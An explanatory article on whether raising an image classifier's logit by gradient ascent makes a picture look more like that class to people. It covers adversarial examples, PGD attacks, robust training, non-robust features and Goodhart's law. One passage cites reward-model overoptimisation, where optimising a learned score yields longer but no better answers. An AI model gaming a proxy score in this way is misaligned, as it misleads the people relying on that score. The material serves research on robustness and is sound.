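# Does raising an image classifier's score for a class make the image look more like that class to people?

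## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "frog". Anyone who has the program can also use it to alter pictures, for example by changing the pixels in a photograph of a dog a little at a time so that the score for "dog" goes up. Someone who looks at the result may find the dog easier to recognise, or may see the same photograph as before, perhaps with some grain over it, even though the score is much higher.

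Researchers have found that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, altered photographs of 16 kinds of animal, including dogs, to raise the score of the animal pictured, and showed each photograph to viewers for 17 milliseconds. Viewers named the right animal in 75% of the unaltered photographs and in as many as 84% of the altered ones. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, say that with an ordinary network the result is usually a grainy version of the original picture. The procedures are nearly the same but the networks differ, so the open question is how much of a given rise in score people can see, and what determines it. The question also interests people outside vision research because it is a small, testable case of optimising hard for a score assigned by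 a trained model. OpenAI describes images that fool classifiers as a concrete problem in AI safety, and AI safety writers have asked the same question about cats and human faces.

### Logits, the softmax and gradients

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. At a size common in these experiments, 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, the list has 150,528 entries, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A neural-network classifier puts this list through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw number for each class. That raw number is the class's *logit*. It has no fixed range and can be negative. A last step, the *softmax*, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

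$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of class $t$ and the sum runs over all the classes.

A class's probability can rise without its logit rising. If a photograph gets logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for frog, the softmax gives dog a probability of about 87%. If a change to the picture then lowers the cat logit to 1 and leaves the other two alone, the probability of dog rises to about 96%, although the dog logit has not changed and nothing doglike has been added to the picture. A rise in probability (or "confidence", as many papers call it) may therefore only mean that other classes' logits have fallen, so the logit is the better measure for this question. The logit is also easier to raise. The probability flattens out close to 0 and 1, which leaves little slope to follow when a picture starts out looking like something else. Lecture slides from the University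 of Oslo (2021) recommend using the logit as best practice for this kind of procedure.

Raising a logit requires its *gradient*, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. Each number is the rate at which the logit would change if that colour value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a closely related method that uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity, then shifts all the pixels at once.

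Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calculates the effect for a score that is a weighted total of the pixel values. If each of $n$ values moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With $n$ = 150,528, an average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the score rises by about 5.9. In the example above, that would raise the "frog" score above the "dog" score with no visible frog in the image. Real networks are not weighted totals, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like them for the calculation to apply, and showed that attacks based on it work.

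### Climbing within a budget

*Logit ascent* repeats the gradient step many times. Write $x$ for the original picture and $\delta_k$ for the total change after $k$ steps. Then

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\, z_t(x+\delta_k)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon$, the projection, pulls the change back whenever it has grown beyond $\epsilon$, the *perturbation budget*. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a loop of this form for 200 steps at their smallest budget and 2,000 at their largest.

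A budget needs a measure of how much the picture has changed, and two measures are the most common. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Projection under this norm shrinks the whole change in proportion. Gaziv and his co-authors give some reference distances for pictures of the size above. The largest possible distance, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, is about 388. Two photographs picked from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of up to about 30 don't impair people's ability to recognise objects. An ℓ2 budget of 30 is enough to move every colour value by about 8% of its range, or to turn a black patch of 17 by 17 pixels white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Ascent can produce either kind of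 change, or anything in between.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Projection under this norm clips each value separately, so changing one corner less doesn't allow a larger change in another, and a small ℓ∞ budget rules out the white patch. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets every value in the picture change by one brightness level. The ℓ2 length of such a change is at most about 1.5, far below the budget of 30 at which Gaziv and his co-authors got their main results. On its own, "ε = 8" can therefore mean a barely visible change or an impossible one, depending on the norm, the picture's size and the pixel scale.

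### One algorithm under several names

People who run this loop to make a network give wrong answers call it an attack, usually *projected gradient descent* or PGD ("descent" because they lower a loss, where others raise a score). The Oslo slides describe a simple version, which starts with a photograph of one class and repeatedly adds the gradient of another class's logit until that other class has the highest score. Talbot and his co-authors use the same loop to raise the score of the class the photograph already shows, and call this "enhancement".

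Other work also shows how closely these methods are related. Gaziv and colleagues used one algorithm to drive a picture either away from its own class or towards a chosen one, changing only the class label and the sign of the gradient. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used targeted PGD to generate realistic pictures from blurry random seeds, and described the results as "essentially adversarial examples". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from a nearly blank picture and set no perturbation budget.

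| Work | Starting picture | Target class | Budget | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oslo | Photograph | A different class | None fixed; small steps, to keep differences barely visible | Any pretrained classifier |
| Talbot and colleagues, animals | Photograph | The class it shows | ℓ2, up to 20 | Robust |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | Photograph | Each of eight other classes | ℓ2, mainly up to 30 | Standard and robust |
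| Kaur and colleagues | Photograph | A different class | ℓ2, 40 | Standard and robust |
| Santurkar and colleagues, generation | Random seed with the class's average colours and layout | The seed's class | ℓ2 | Robust |
| Nguyen and colleagues, gradient runs | Average of ImageNet plus slight noise | Any class | None | Standard |

These groups optimize slightly different quantities. Some use the logit alone, while others use the softmax probability or the training loss. For moths and medical images, Talbot and his co-authors also lowered the logits of the competing classes. But nearly all of the difference between an attack and an enhancement comes from the starting picture, the target, the budget and the network. Whether the result counts as an attack or an enhancement depends on how people see it.

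An *adversarial example* usually means a picture that someone has altered so that a network's answer changes but people's answer does not. The standard example comes from Goodfellow and his co-authors, who changed a photograph of a panda too faintly for people to see and made a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Many technical definitions require only that the altered picture be very close to the original, assuming that people will then give the same answer. That assumption holds for very small budgets but becomes doubtful at the larger budgets in the table, which is how Santurkar and her co-authors could apply the term to pictures that plainly resemble their target class.

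A *fooling image* is a picture that people cannot recognise as anything in particular but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Nguyen and his co-authors produced such images in several ways, including by running gradient ascent until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. Fooling images have no original photograph, such as one of a dog or a panda, whose classification could have changed.

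### Standard and robust networks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, small on a set of labelled pictures. The result is a *standard network*. *Adversarial training* puts an attack inside that process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

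$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part, the maximum, searches the set $S$ of allowed changes for the one that makes the loss $L$ on picture $x$ with correct label $y$ as large as possible. The outer part, the minimum, then chooses the weights $\theta$ so that this worst-case loss is small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each training picture and trains on the altered copy, with the correct label still attached. A network that has learned in this way to keep its answer under small changes is a *robust network*. (Adversarial training is the main route to one, though Kaur and her co-authors also used another, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the picture.)

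The training budget and the budget for later ascent are set separately. Gaziv and his co-authors trained networks at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to alter pictures at budgets of up to 50. The training formula only penalises a network for changing its answer too easily, and has no term that rewards gradients people can interpret. Yet *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) states as settled background that ascent on a robust classifier adds meaningful features of the target class, while ascent on a non-robust one makes imperceptible and meaningless changes. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify how much of a robust network's gain in score people can see.

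### What a higher logit can mean

If a picture looks more like a dog to people after ascent has raised its dog logit, that is a *human-meaningful gain*. The evidence for it has to come from people identifying the animal as a dog more often, or choosing the altered picture over the original when asked which looks more like a dog.

The network may also have responded to a pattern that correlates with dogs in real photographs but that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets are full of such patterns, which are highly predictive but brittle, and called them *non-robust features*. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) restates the definition by calling a feature useful if it correlates with the class across the dataset, and robust if that correlation survives the worst change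 the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. A network that relies on one has made no mistake by the standard of its training, since the pattern helped it classify real photographs correctly. Ascent can then add the pattern to a picture without adding a visible dog.

Finally, the pattern may predict nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The change exploits a spot where this network's boundary between classes happens to be badly placed, without adding or removing a feature of the data.

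A non-robust feature and a bug look alike to a viewer, and both count as *exploitation*, meaning that the logit rises while people's judgement of the class stays the same or gets worse. To tell them apart, one can train a fresh network on the altered pictures, each labelled with the class that the ascent aimed at, and check whether it classifies ordinary photographs correctly. If it does, the alterations carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and his co-authors got this result, which is the best reason to believe that non-robust features exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that if such features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The line between non-robust features and bugs is therefore still in dispute.

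A common check on ascent is to show the result to a second network that took no part in it. This should catch a bug specific to one set of weights, but it may well miss a non-robust feature, which the second network has probably learned from the same photographs. Nguyen and his co-authors found that some of their fooling images fooled two separately trained networks, while others fooled only the network used to produce them. Agreement between networks is thus weak evidence that people would agree too. A single run of ascent can also mix all of these ingredients, so it is useful to ask what share of a gain people can see.

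### Small gains and the highest-scoring picture

Two different questions hide in the phrase "does a higher score mean more dog?" One concerns a small gain: whether a photograph that ascent has altered within a modest budget looks more like a dog than it did before. The other concerns the unconstrained maximum, the picture with the highest dog logit of all possible pictures, and whether that picture would be the most doglike one. (It exists, since pixel values can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but ascent has no guarantee of finding it.)

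Even if small increases in a class's score make an image look more like that class, large increases may not. Training has had some chance to shape the score close to real photographs, but none far from all of them. Nguyen and his co-authors offer this as their leading explanation of fooling images. They suggest that the region of picture space a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the part real examples occupy, and that deep inside it the confidence can be very high even when the image resembles nothing. A larger budget is not always better even well short of that extreme. In the animal experiment of Talbot and his co-authors, the gains in accuracy seemed to level off as the budget grew. When they raised the score for "benign mole" in skin photographs with large budgets, the moles tended towards smooth, uniform blobs. The blobs did show one real difference from melanoma,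 which tends to be irregular, but they had lost most of the variety of actual moles.

If people see no change at a small budget, raising the score may have exploited the network, or it may have begun to add the right features too faintly for anyone to notice. Only a larger budget or a more sensitive way of asking people can distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on both questions comes from theory about what a classifier's score should track and from studies of the pictures that ascent produces. Researchers have inspected these pictures, shown them to people and tested them against monkeys' responses. Engineers have also used classifier scores to steer and grade image generators, which applies the same optimisation at a much larger scale.

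## What a classifier's score measures in theory

The labels on a classifier's training pictures record which class each picture belongs to, but not how doglike one dog is compared with another, so training doesn't require the dog score to measure that. Mathematically, the score can rise in several ways without the picture looking more like a dog, and some of them exist even in a classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible.

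### The part of a logit that training leaves free

In the earlier example a photograph had logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for frog. Adding 10 to each gives 15, 13 and 11, and the softmax still gives dog a probability of about 87%. The amount added can even vary from picture to picture. If $g(x)$ is any function of the picture $x$, then

$$\frac{e^{z_t(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_t(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}=p_t(x)$$

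The training loss depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so training determines the differences between logits but not their common level. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* how this affects gradients. Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but changes the dog logit's gradient from $\nabla z_t$ to $\nabla z_t+\nabla g$. Because $g$ can be any function, the new gradient can point in any direction.

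In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered the ImageNet classifier VGG19 in a way that changed its logits but not its probabilities. They summed the activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Heatmaps meant to show an object's location then moved to the top-left corner when computed from the logits, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog, but did not move when computed from the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas did not run gradient ascent on the altered network, but ascent on any of its logits would also follow the gradient of the added term, so much of the rise in the "dog" logit could come from activity in one corner. Further training would not remove the term, because it does not affect the loss.

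The added term cancels from any difference between logits. One such difference is the *log-odds* of a class against all the others:

$$L_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=z_t-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{z_j}$$

The log-odds $L_t$ has no upper limit, so it avoids the flat regions that make a probability hard to increase. The gradient of $p_t$ is $p_t(1-p_t)$ times the gradient of $L_t$, so the two gradients point the same way and differ only in length. Like the probability, the log-odds for "dog" can rise because the picture looks less like a cat. The raw logit has a different weakness, since it can rise through a term that has nothing to do with dogs.

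Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add a shared term $g(x)$ to the logits. The loss gradients for the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the part common to all classes at its small random starting value, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it further. An ordinary network's logits should therefore average close to zero on most images, which makes the dog logit roughly a score for dog relative to the average class. But this depends on how the network was trained, and the logits of another network with identical class probabilities may not average close to zero.

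### The term that Bayes' rule divides out

A classifier's probability for a class, given a picture, is an estimate of the quantity on the left of Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)+\log p(y)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability a classifier assigns to class $y$ given picture $x$ is $p(y\mid x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, where $p(x\mid y)$ is how common the picture is among pictures of that class, $p(x)$ is how common it is among all pictures, and $p(y)$ is how common the class is. Changing the picture to raise the score leaves $p(y)$ constant. If "more doglike" means more typical of dogs, it means a higher $p(x\mid y)$. But the score can rise without any increase in $p(x\mid y)$ if the picture becomes rarer overall. A picture with a density of $10^{-50}$ among dogs and $10^{-60}$ among everything else gets a dog probability of almost exactly 1, even if every real photograph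 of a dog has a far higher density among dogs.

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives $\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$. Getting from the classifier's answer to typicality therefore requires adding $\log p(x)$, which depends on the picture and not on the class, just like the free function $g(x)$. So the shift argument and Bayes' rule describe the same missing term. If a network's $g(x)$ happened to equal $\log p(x)$, its dog logit would measure, up to a constant, how common a picture is among pictures of dogs. Ascent would then lead towards the most typical dog pictures, but nothing in the loss makes $g(x)$ equal $\log p(x)$.

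Srinivas and Fleuret treated each logit as the logarithm of an implied density of images. They suggested that ordinary training makes this density match the real one to some extent by accident, which would explain why ordinary networks' gradients have any recognisable structure. They tested the idea with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary network gave noisy copies of pictures a higher implied density than the originals, so the match was limited. They then trained a second network with an extra term that pulls the implied density towards the real one, and a third to make the match worse. They ran gradient ascent from random inputs on each network and had a separately trained classifier judge the results. It recognised the intended class in 73% of the second network's pictures, 59% of the ordinary one's and 16% of the third's.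 These results support their idea, but none of the pictures looked realistic, and a simpler penalty on the size of the gradients did better still, at 80%.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from pure noise and adjusted it to raise the log-probability of a class until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. With a standard network, the results still looked like noise. The researchers also estimated how many independent directions these images vary in. For CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten classes, they got about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Part of that contrast comes from the procedure, since every run starts from fresh noise that already varies in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the network is confident. The runs do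 show that almost any noise image needs only a small change for the network to label it "cat" with confidence.

Using a classifier that models both the images and their labels does not necessarily solve this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on handwritten digits, and it misclassified under 1% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarially altered ones. A network that modelled the distribution of images more accurately might do better.

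### Why faint changes add up

In the earlier linear calculation, moving every colour value one brightness level in the direction that raises the score increased it by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically change the score by only about 0.015. The first effect is larger by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of colour values. Grain that looks equally faint to people can therefore have very different effects on a classifier, depending on whether it aligns with the weights.

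Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model converts a weighted total of the pixel values into a probability, which is simple enough to calculate exactly how changing the pixels affects the score. Its error rate was 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of shifts didn't look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

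The ordinary differences between classes also add up over the pixels, so a larger picture does not automatically make a faint change powerful relative to the gap in score between a real dog and a real cat. But a larger picture does let a classifier succeed by combining thousands of features that are each almost useless alone, and changing each one by an amount too small to see can then cancel their combined effect.

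In one experiment, whether larger pictures were easier to attack depended on how the change to the picture was measured. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them. They report that larger pictures are consistently easier to attack, measured by the mean squared change per colour value. For one network that compressed photographs of vegetable seeds before classifying them, the change needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell from 0.0000294 at the smallest size to 0.0000066 at the largest. But the largest pictures have 39 times as many colour values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length of that change rose from about 0.6 to about 1.8.

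### A worked example

Suppose a picture consists of 10,001 independent features and shows either a dog or a cat, with equal probability. People can see one feature, perhaps the length of the snout. Its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +2 for dogs and −2 for cats. The other 10,000 features are too faint for people to see. They have the same spread, but their averages are only +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a very similar model, with one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many faint ones.

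For a feature $x_i$ with class averages $\pm\mu_i$ and unit variance, the log-odds of dog is

$$\log\frac{e^{-(x_i-\mu_i)^2/2}}{e^{-(x_i+\mu_i)^2/2}}=2\mu_i x_i$$

Because the features are independent, the log-odds for the whole picture is the sum:

$$L(x)=4x_1+0.1\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001}x_i$$

The gradient is thus 4 on the visible feature and 0.1 on each faint one. Under an ℓ2 budget, the change that raises the score most is proportional to the gradient, whose length is $\sqrt{4^2+10{,}000\times 0.1^2}=\sqrt{116}\approx 10.8$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it moves every feature by the full amount allowed. Both budgets are measured in standard deviations, not the pixel units used for photographs.

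| | ℓ2 budget of 1 | ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the visible feature | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Change in each faint feature | 0.0093 | 0.05 |
| Gain in log-odds from the visible feature | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Gain from all the faint features | 9.3 | 50 |
| Total gain | 10.8 | 50.2 |
| Share from the faint features | 86% | 99.6% |

The classifier in this example has the lowest possible error, which requires using the faint features with exactly the weights above. The visible feature alone identifies the animal 97.7% of the time, or about one error in 44 pictures. A single faint feature is right only 52% of the time, but all of them together give about one error in 3.5 million. Ignoring them would therefore cause many more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and his co-authors proved a version of this trade-off. In their model, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary pictures keeps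 at most 19% accuracy when an attacker may shift each feature by twice the faint features' average.

People can see a change even when the visible share is low. In the example, the average cat picture has a log-odds of −58, and ascent under the ℓ2 norm moves it in a straight line towards the average dog picture. At a length of 5.4, the log-odds and the visible feature (the snout) both reach zero, halfway between the two animals. A viewer is undecided at that point, and further ascent produces a visible dog, even though only 14% of the gain comes from the snout. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 0.058 brings the log-odds to zero. The snout has then moved only 0.058 of the 4 units between cats and dogs, and the viewer still sees a cat.

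The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition for linear classifiers: adversarial examples exist where a picture lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary. If we take the viewer's boundary as the true one, the average cat meets this condition under ℓ∞, where it lies 2 from the viewer's boundary and 0.058 from the classifier's. It fails the condition under ℓ2, where those distances are 2 and 5.4. Following the same classifier's gradient from the same picture can therefore produce either an adversarial example or a convincing dog, depending on whether the size of the change is measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

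### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. AI safety writers apply his law to any measure that stands in for a goal, as the log-odds does here for the visible feature. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

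*Regressional Goodhart* requires only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal. In the worked example, if someone selects unaltered dog photographs whose log-odds is 10.8 above the dog average, on average 14% of that excess comes from the visible feature, the same share as in ℓ2 ascent. This loss is predictable, so one can allow for it in advance, and *Embedded Agency* describes this form as the easiest to beat. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity of the effect depends on how the error is distributed. If the measure equals the goal plus a normally distributed error, the effect is weak. But if extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), higher scores go with lower values of the goal among the top values of the measure. The worked example has a weak effect by construction, but a real network's logit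 may not.

The *causal* form concerns the difference between selecting pictures and altering them. In a real photograph, the dog causes both the snout and the faint patterns, so painting in the patterns does not add a dog. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model learns to favour length, and optimising against it yields longer answers that are no better. The paper's expectation was that this form would behave much like the regressional one in its experiments. In the worked example, that holds for ℓ2 ascent but not for ℓ∞ ascent, where the visible share is 0.4% rather than the 14% that selection would predict.

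*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation leaves the range in which measure and goal were correlated. The log-odds in the example keeps rising as the snout value grows. A snout value of 10 contributes 40 to it, against 8 for the average dog, although that snout is about $10^{14}$ times rarer among dogs than an average one. Real networks behave similarly. Goodfellow and his co-authors fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of the samples. Salvatore and his co-authors ran ascent on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and required a score of at least 0.6, about twice what real photographs score against simple captions. The resulting pictures looked like noise, and a caption of random letters worked as well as "a photo of a bedroom". A score that falls off with distance from known examples avoids this.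 Goodfellow and his co-authors found that a network of that type made no confident predictions on noise, but it generalised poorly.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines *adversarial Goodhart* as involving adversaries who try to game the measure. That describes an attacker who picks an ℓ∞ budget so that viewers won't notice the change, but not someone who hopes that gradient ascent will produce a more convincing dog. In the LessWrong post *The Goodhart Game* (2019), John_Maxwell goes further and calls the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law little more than an intuition pump. He argues that under Goodhart's law, nobody is searching for an input that the system gets wrong. The system picks an input to maximise something, and the two situations are alike only in that the system does badly on some inputs. He is right that the motives differ,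 but his objection is weaker for logit ascent. The attacker and the optimiser run the same loop on the same gradient, and how much of the change people can see depends on the starting picture and the budget, not on intent.

### Where real images depart from the example

Several of the example's assumptions fail for photographs, and the failures don't all have the same effect. The example gives every feature the same spread, but in natural images fine detail varies far less than broad patches of light and dark. The gradient on a feature is proportional to the gap between its class averages divided by its variance. A faint feature with averages of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 would have a gradient of 10, compared with 4 for the visible feature. Gradient ascent would then no longer move the image straight toward the average dog, even under the ℓ2 norm.

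The example also assumes that the classifier uses the exact class averages, but a real one estimates them from a limited number of pictures. With 400 training pictures, the estimate for each faint feature would be off by about 0.05, which is as large as the true value, and much of the learned weights would be due to chance. Raising the score through that part of the weights would exploit bugs rather than non-robust features. Tsipras and his co-authors make the same point about finite data. They also found that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on real handwritten digits gives weight even to weakly correlated features, as we would expect from the example.

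Real networks are not linear either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along straight lines from ordinary pictures and found many more bends in the direction an attack takes than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems too strong for the adding-up argument, which requires many small effects to push the same way overall and can hold despite many small bends. But because of the bends, we can't calculate the visible share of a large gain from the gradient at the starting picture, as we can in the example.

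The bell curves are a poor model of photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors estimated how much of the space of possible pictures a class takes up, and found that the fraction shrinks at least exponentially as the pictures get larger. Some theorems hold that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread broadly through the space, but the bound from one such theorem becomes uninformative when these estimates are used. A classifier that is both accurate and hard to fool might therefore exist in principle, although the researchers could fool all the networks they trained.

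Theorists still disagree about the main cause of adversarial examples (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes, instead of the linear account, that the learned boundary between classes is tilted and lies close to the real pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere. They report that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changes how robust those networks are.

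The example also oversimplifies human vision. A viewer who cannot see any single faint feature may still notice a texture when thousands of them shift together. The budget at which this happens depends on human vision, so it can't be calculated from the classifier's formula alone. The example assumes rather than shows that the faint features carry real information about the animal. Researchers have tested whether such features exist in photographs by training new networks on altered pictures.

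## Training networks on perturbed images

If the pattern that raises a network's "cat" score also occurs in photographs of cats, a new network trained on pictures altered to include that pattern and labelled "cat" should recognise real cats, even if the altered pictures look like other things to people.

### Relabelling pictures with the wrong class

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet that groups 203 of its classes into nine, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They first trained a standard network on the original photographs. Then, for each training picture, they chose a new class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the picture to that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, enough to shift every colour value by about two brightness levels, and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures. They saved each altered picture with the new class as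 its label, so a photograph that still looked like a bird might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new classes were chosen in two ways. Random relabelling draws a class at random for each picture. Fixed relabelling gives every picture of one class the same new class, the next on the list, so all birds are labelled "cat" and all deer are labelled "dog".

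| Training set | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on real photographs from the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common, so guessing gets 10% right. In the ImageNet subset, by contrast, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. The networks also did well on photographs that other researchers later collected to match CIFAR-10, scoring 55% with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling, so the result doesn't come from quirks of one test set.

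Fixed relabelling gives lower accuracy than random relabelling but better evidence, because a network trained on randomly relabelled pictures can do well by learning a faint version of something people can see. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a single visible feature that has the value +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, and a budget that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages 0 in both groups of pictures before they are altered. The alteration raises the average to +0.1 in those labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A fresh network can learn this slight difference and then do well on real photographs, where the same feature is ten times as strong.

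Under fixed relabelling, every dog in this example gets the label "cat", and its feature value only moves from −1 to −0.9. A network that relied on the feature would learn that negative values mean "cat" and would then misclassify real cats. Visible features therefore make the fresh network less accurate, but it still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features, which a small change to a picture cannot reverse, could contribute to these results. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained a new linear classifier on the altered pictures using only those. It classified 23.5% of real photographs correctly after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling, which is worse than guessing. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since more complicated robust features could leak as well. Some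 of the 63.3% accuracy after random relabelling therefore comes from robust features, but Goh found no such leakage behind the 43.7% after fixed relabelling.

After training with fixed relabelling, Ilyas and colleagues' fresh network gave real photographs their correct class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class ("dog" for a deer) 16.2% of the time. When they used a robust network to make the altered pictures, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Such small changes seldom alter a robust network's output, so the pictures contained little that predicted the new class, and the fresh network learned to label deer as "dogs".

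### What the accuracies leave open

The 43.7% accuracy shows that PGD on a standard network adds some patterns that help to classify real photographs, but not how much of the rise in score those patterns caused. Suppose that 90% of the rise came from bugs in the original network and 10% from predictive patterns. The fresh network could learn both from thousands of examples. If real photographs contain little of what triggers the bugs, learning the bugs would cause few mistakes, and the network could still reach 43.7%.

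The experiment also provides little evidence about what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues describe the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, which is plausible for changes this small, but they report no test with human viewers. Their definition of a robust feature depends on a set of allowed changes, not on what people can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay on the result, suggests that people may miss the patterns because human vision is less acute, or because people cannot grasp fine detail spread over a whole image. If acuity is the limit, a pattern might become visible when ascent strengthens it, but if people cannot grasp such spread-out detail, the pattern might look like grain at any strength.

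The results are also specific to small budgets. Gaziv and his co-authors mainly used an ℓ2 budget of 30, ten times what the relabelling experiment allowed for ImageNet pictures. A change of 30 may alter features that a change of 3 cannot, so ascent at the larger budget can add things that the relabelling experiment was designed to leave out.

Eric Wallace raised a different doubt in 2019, in one of six comments on the paper that the online journal *Distill* published with replies. He suggested that the fresh network was copying the old one, a process called distillation, and showed that networks can also learn from ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the experiment could be described as distillation, but disputed that this undermined their result. They argued that the fresh network could not have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment also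 works when the two networks have different designs. They said it could only have copied features, and that features useless on real photographs would not have given it good accuracy.

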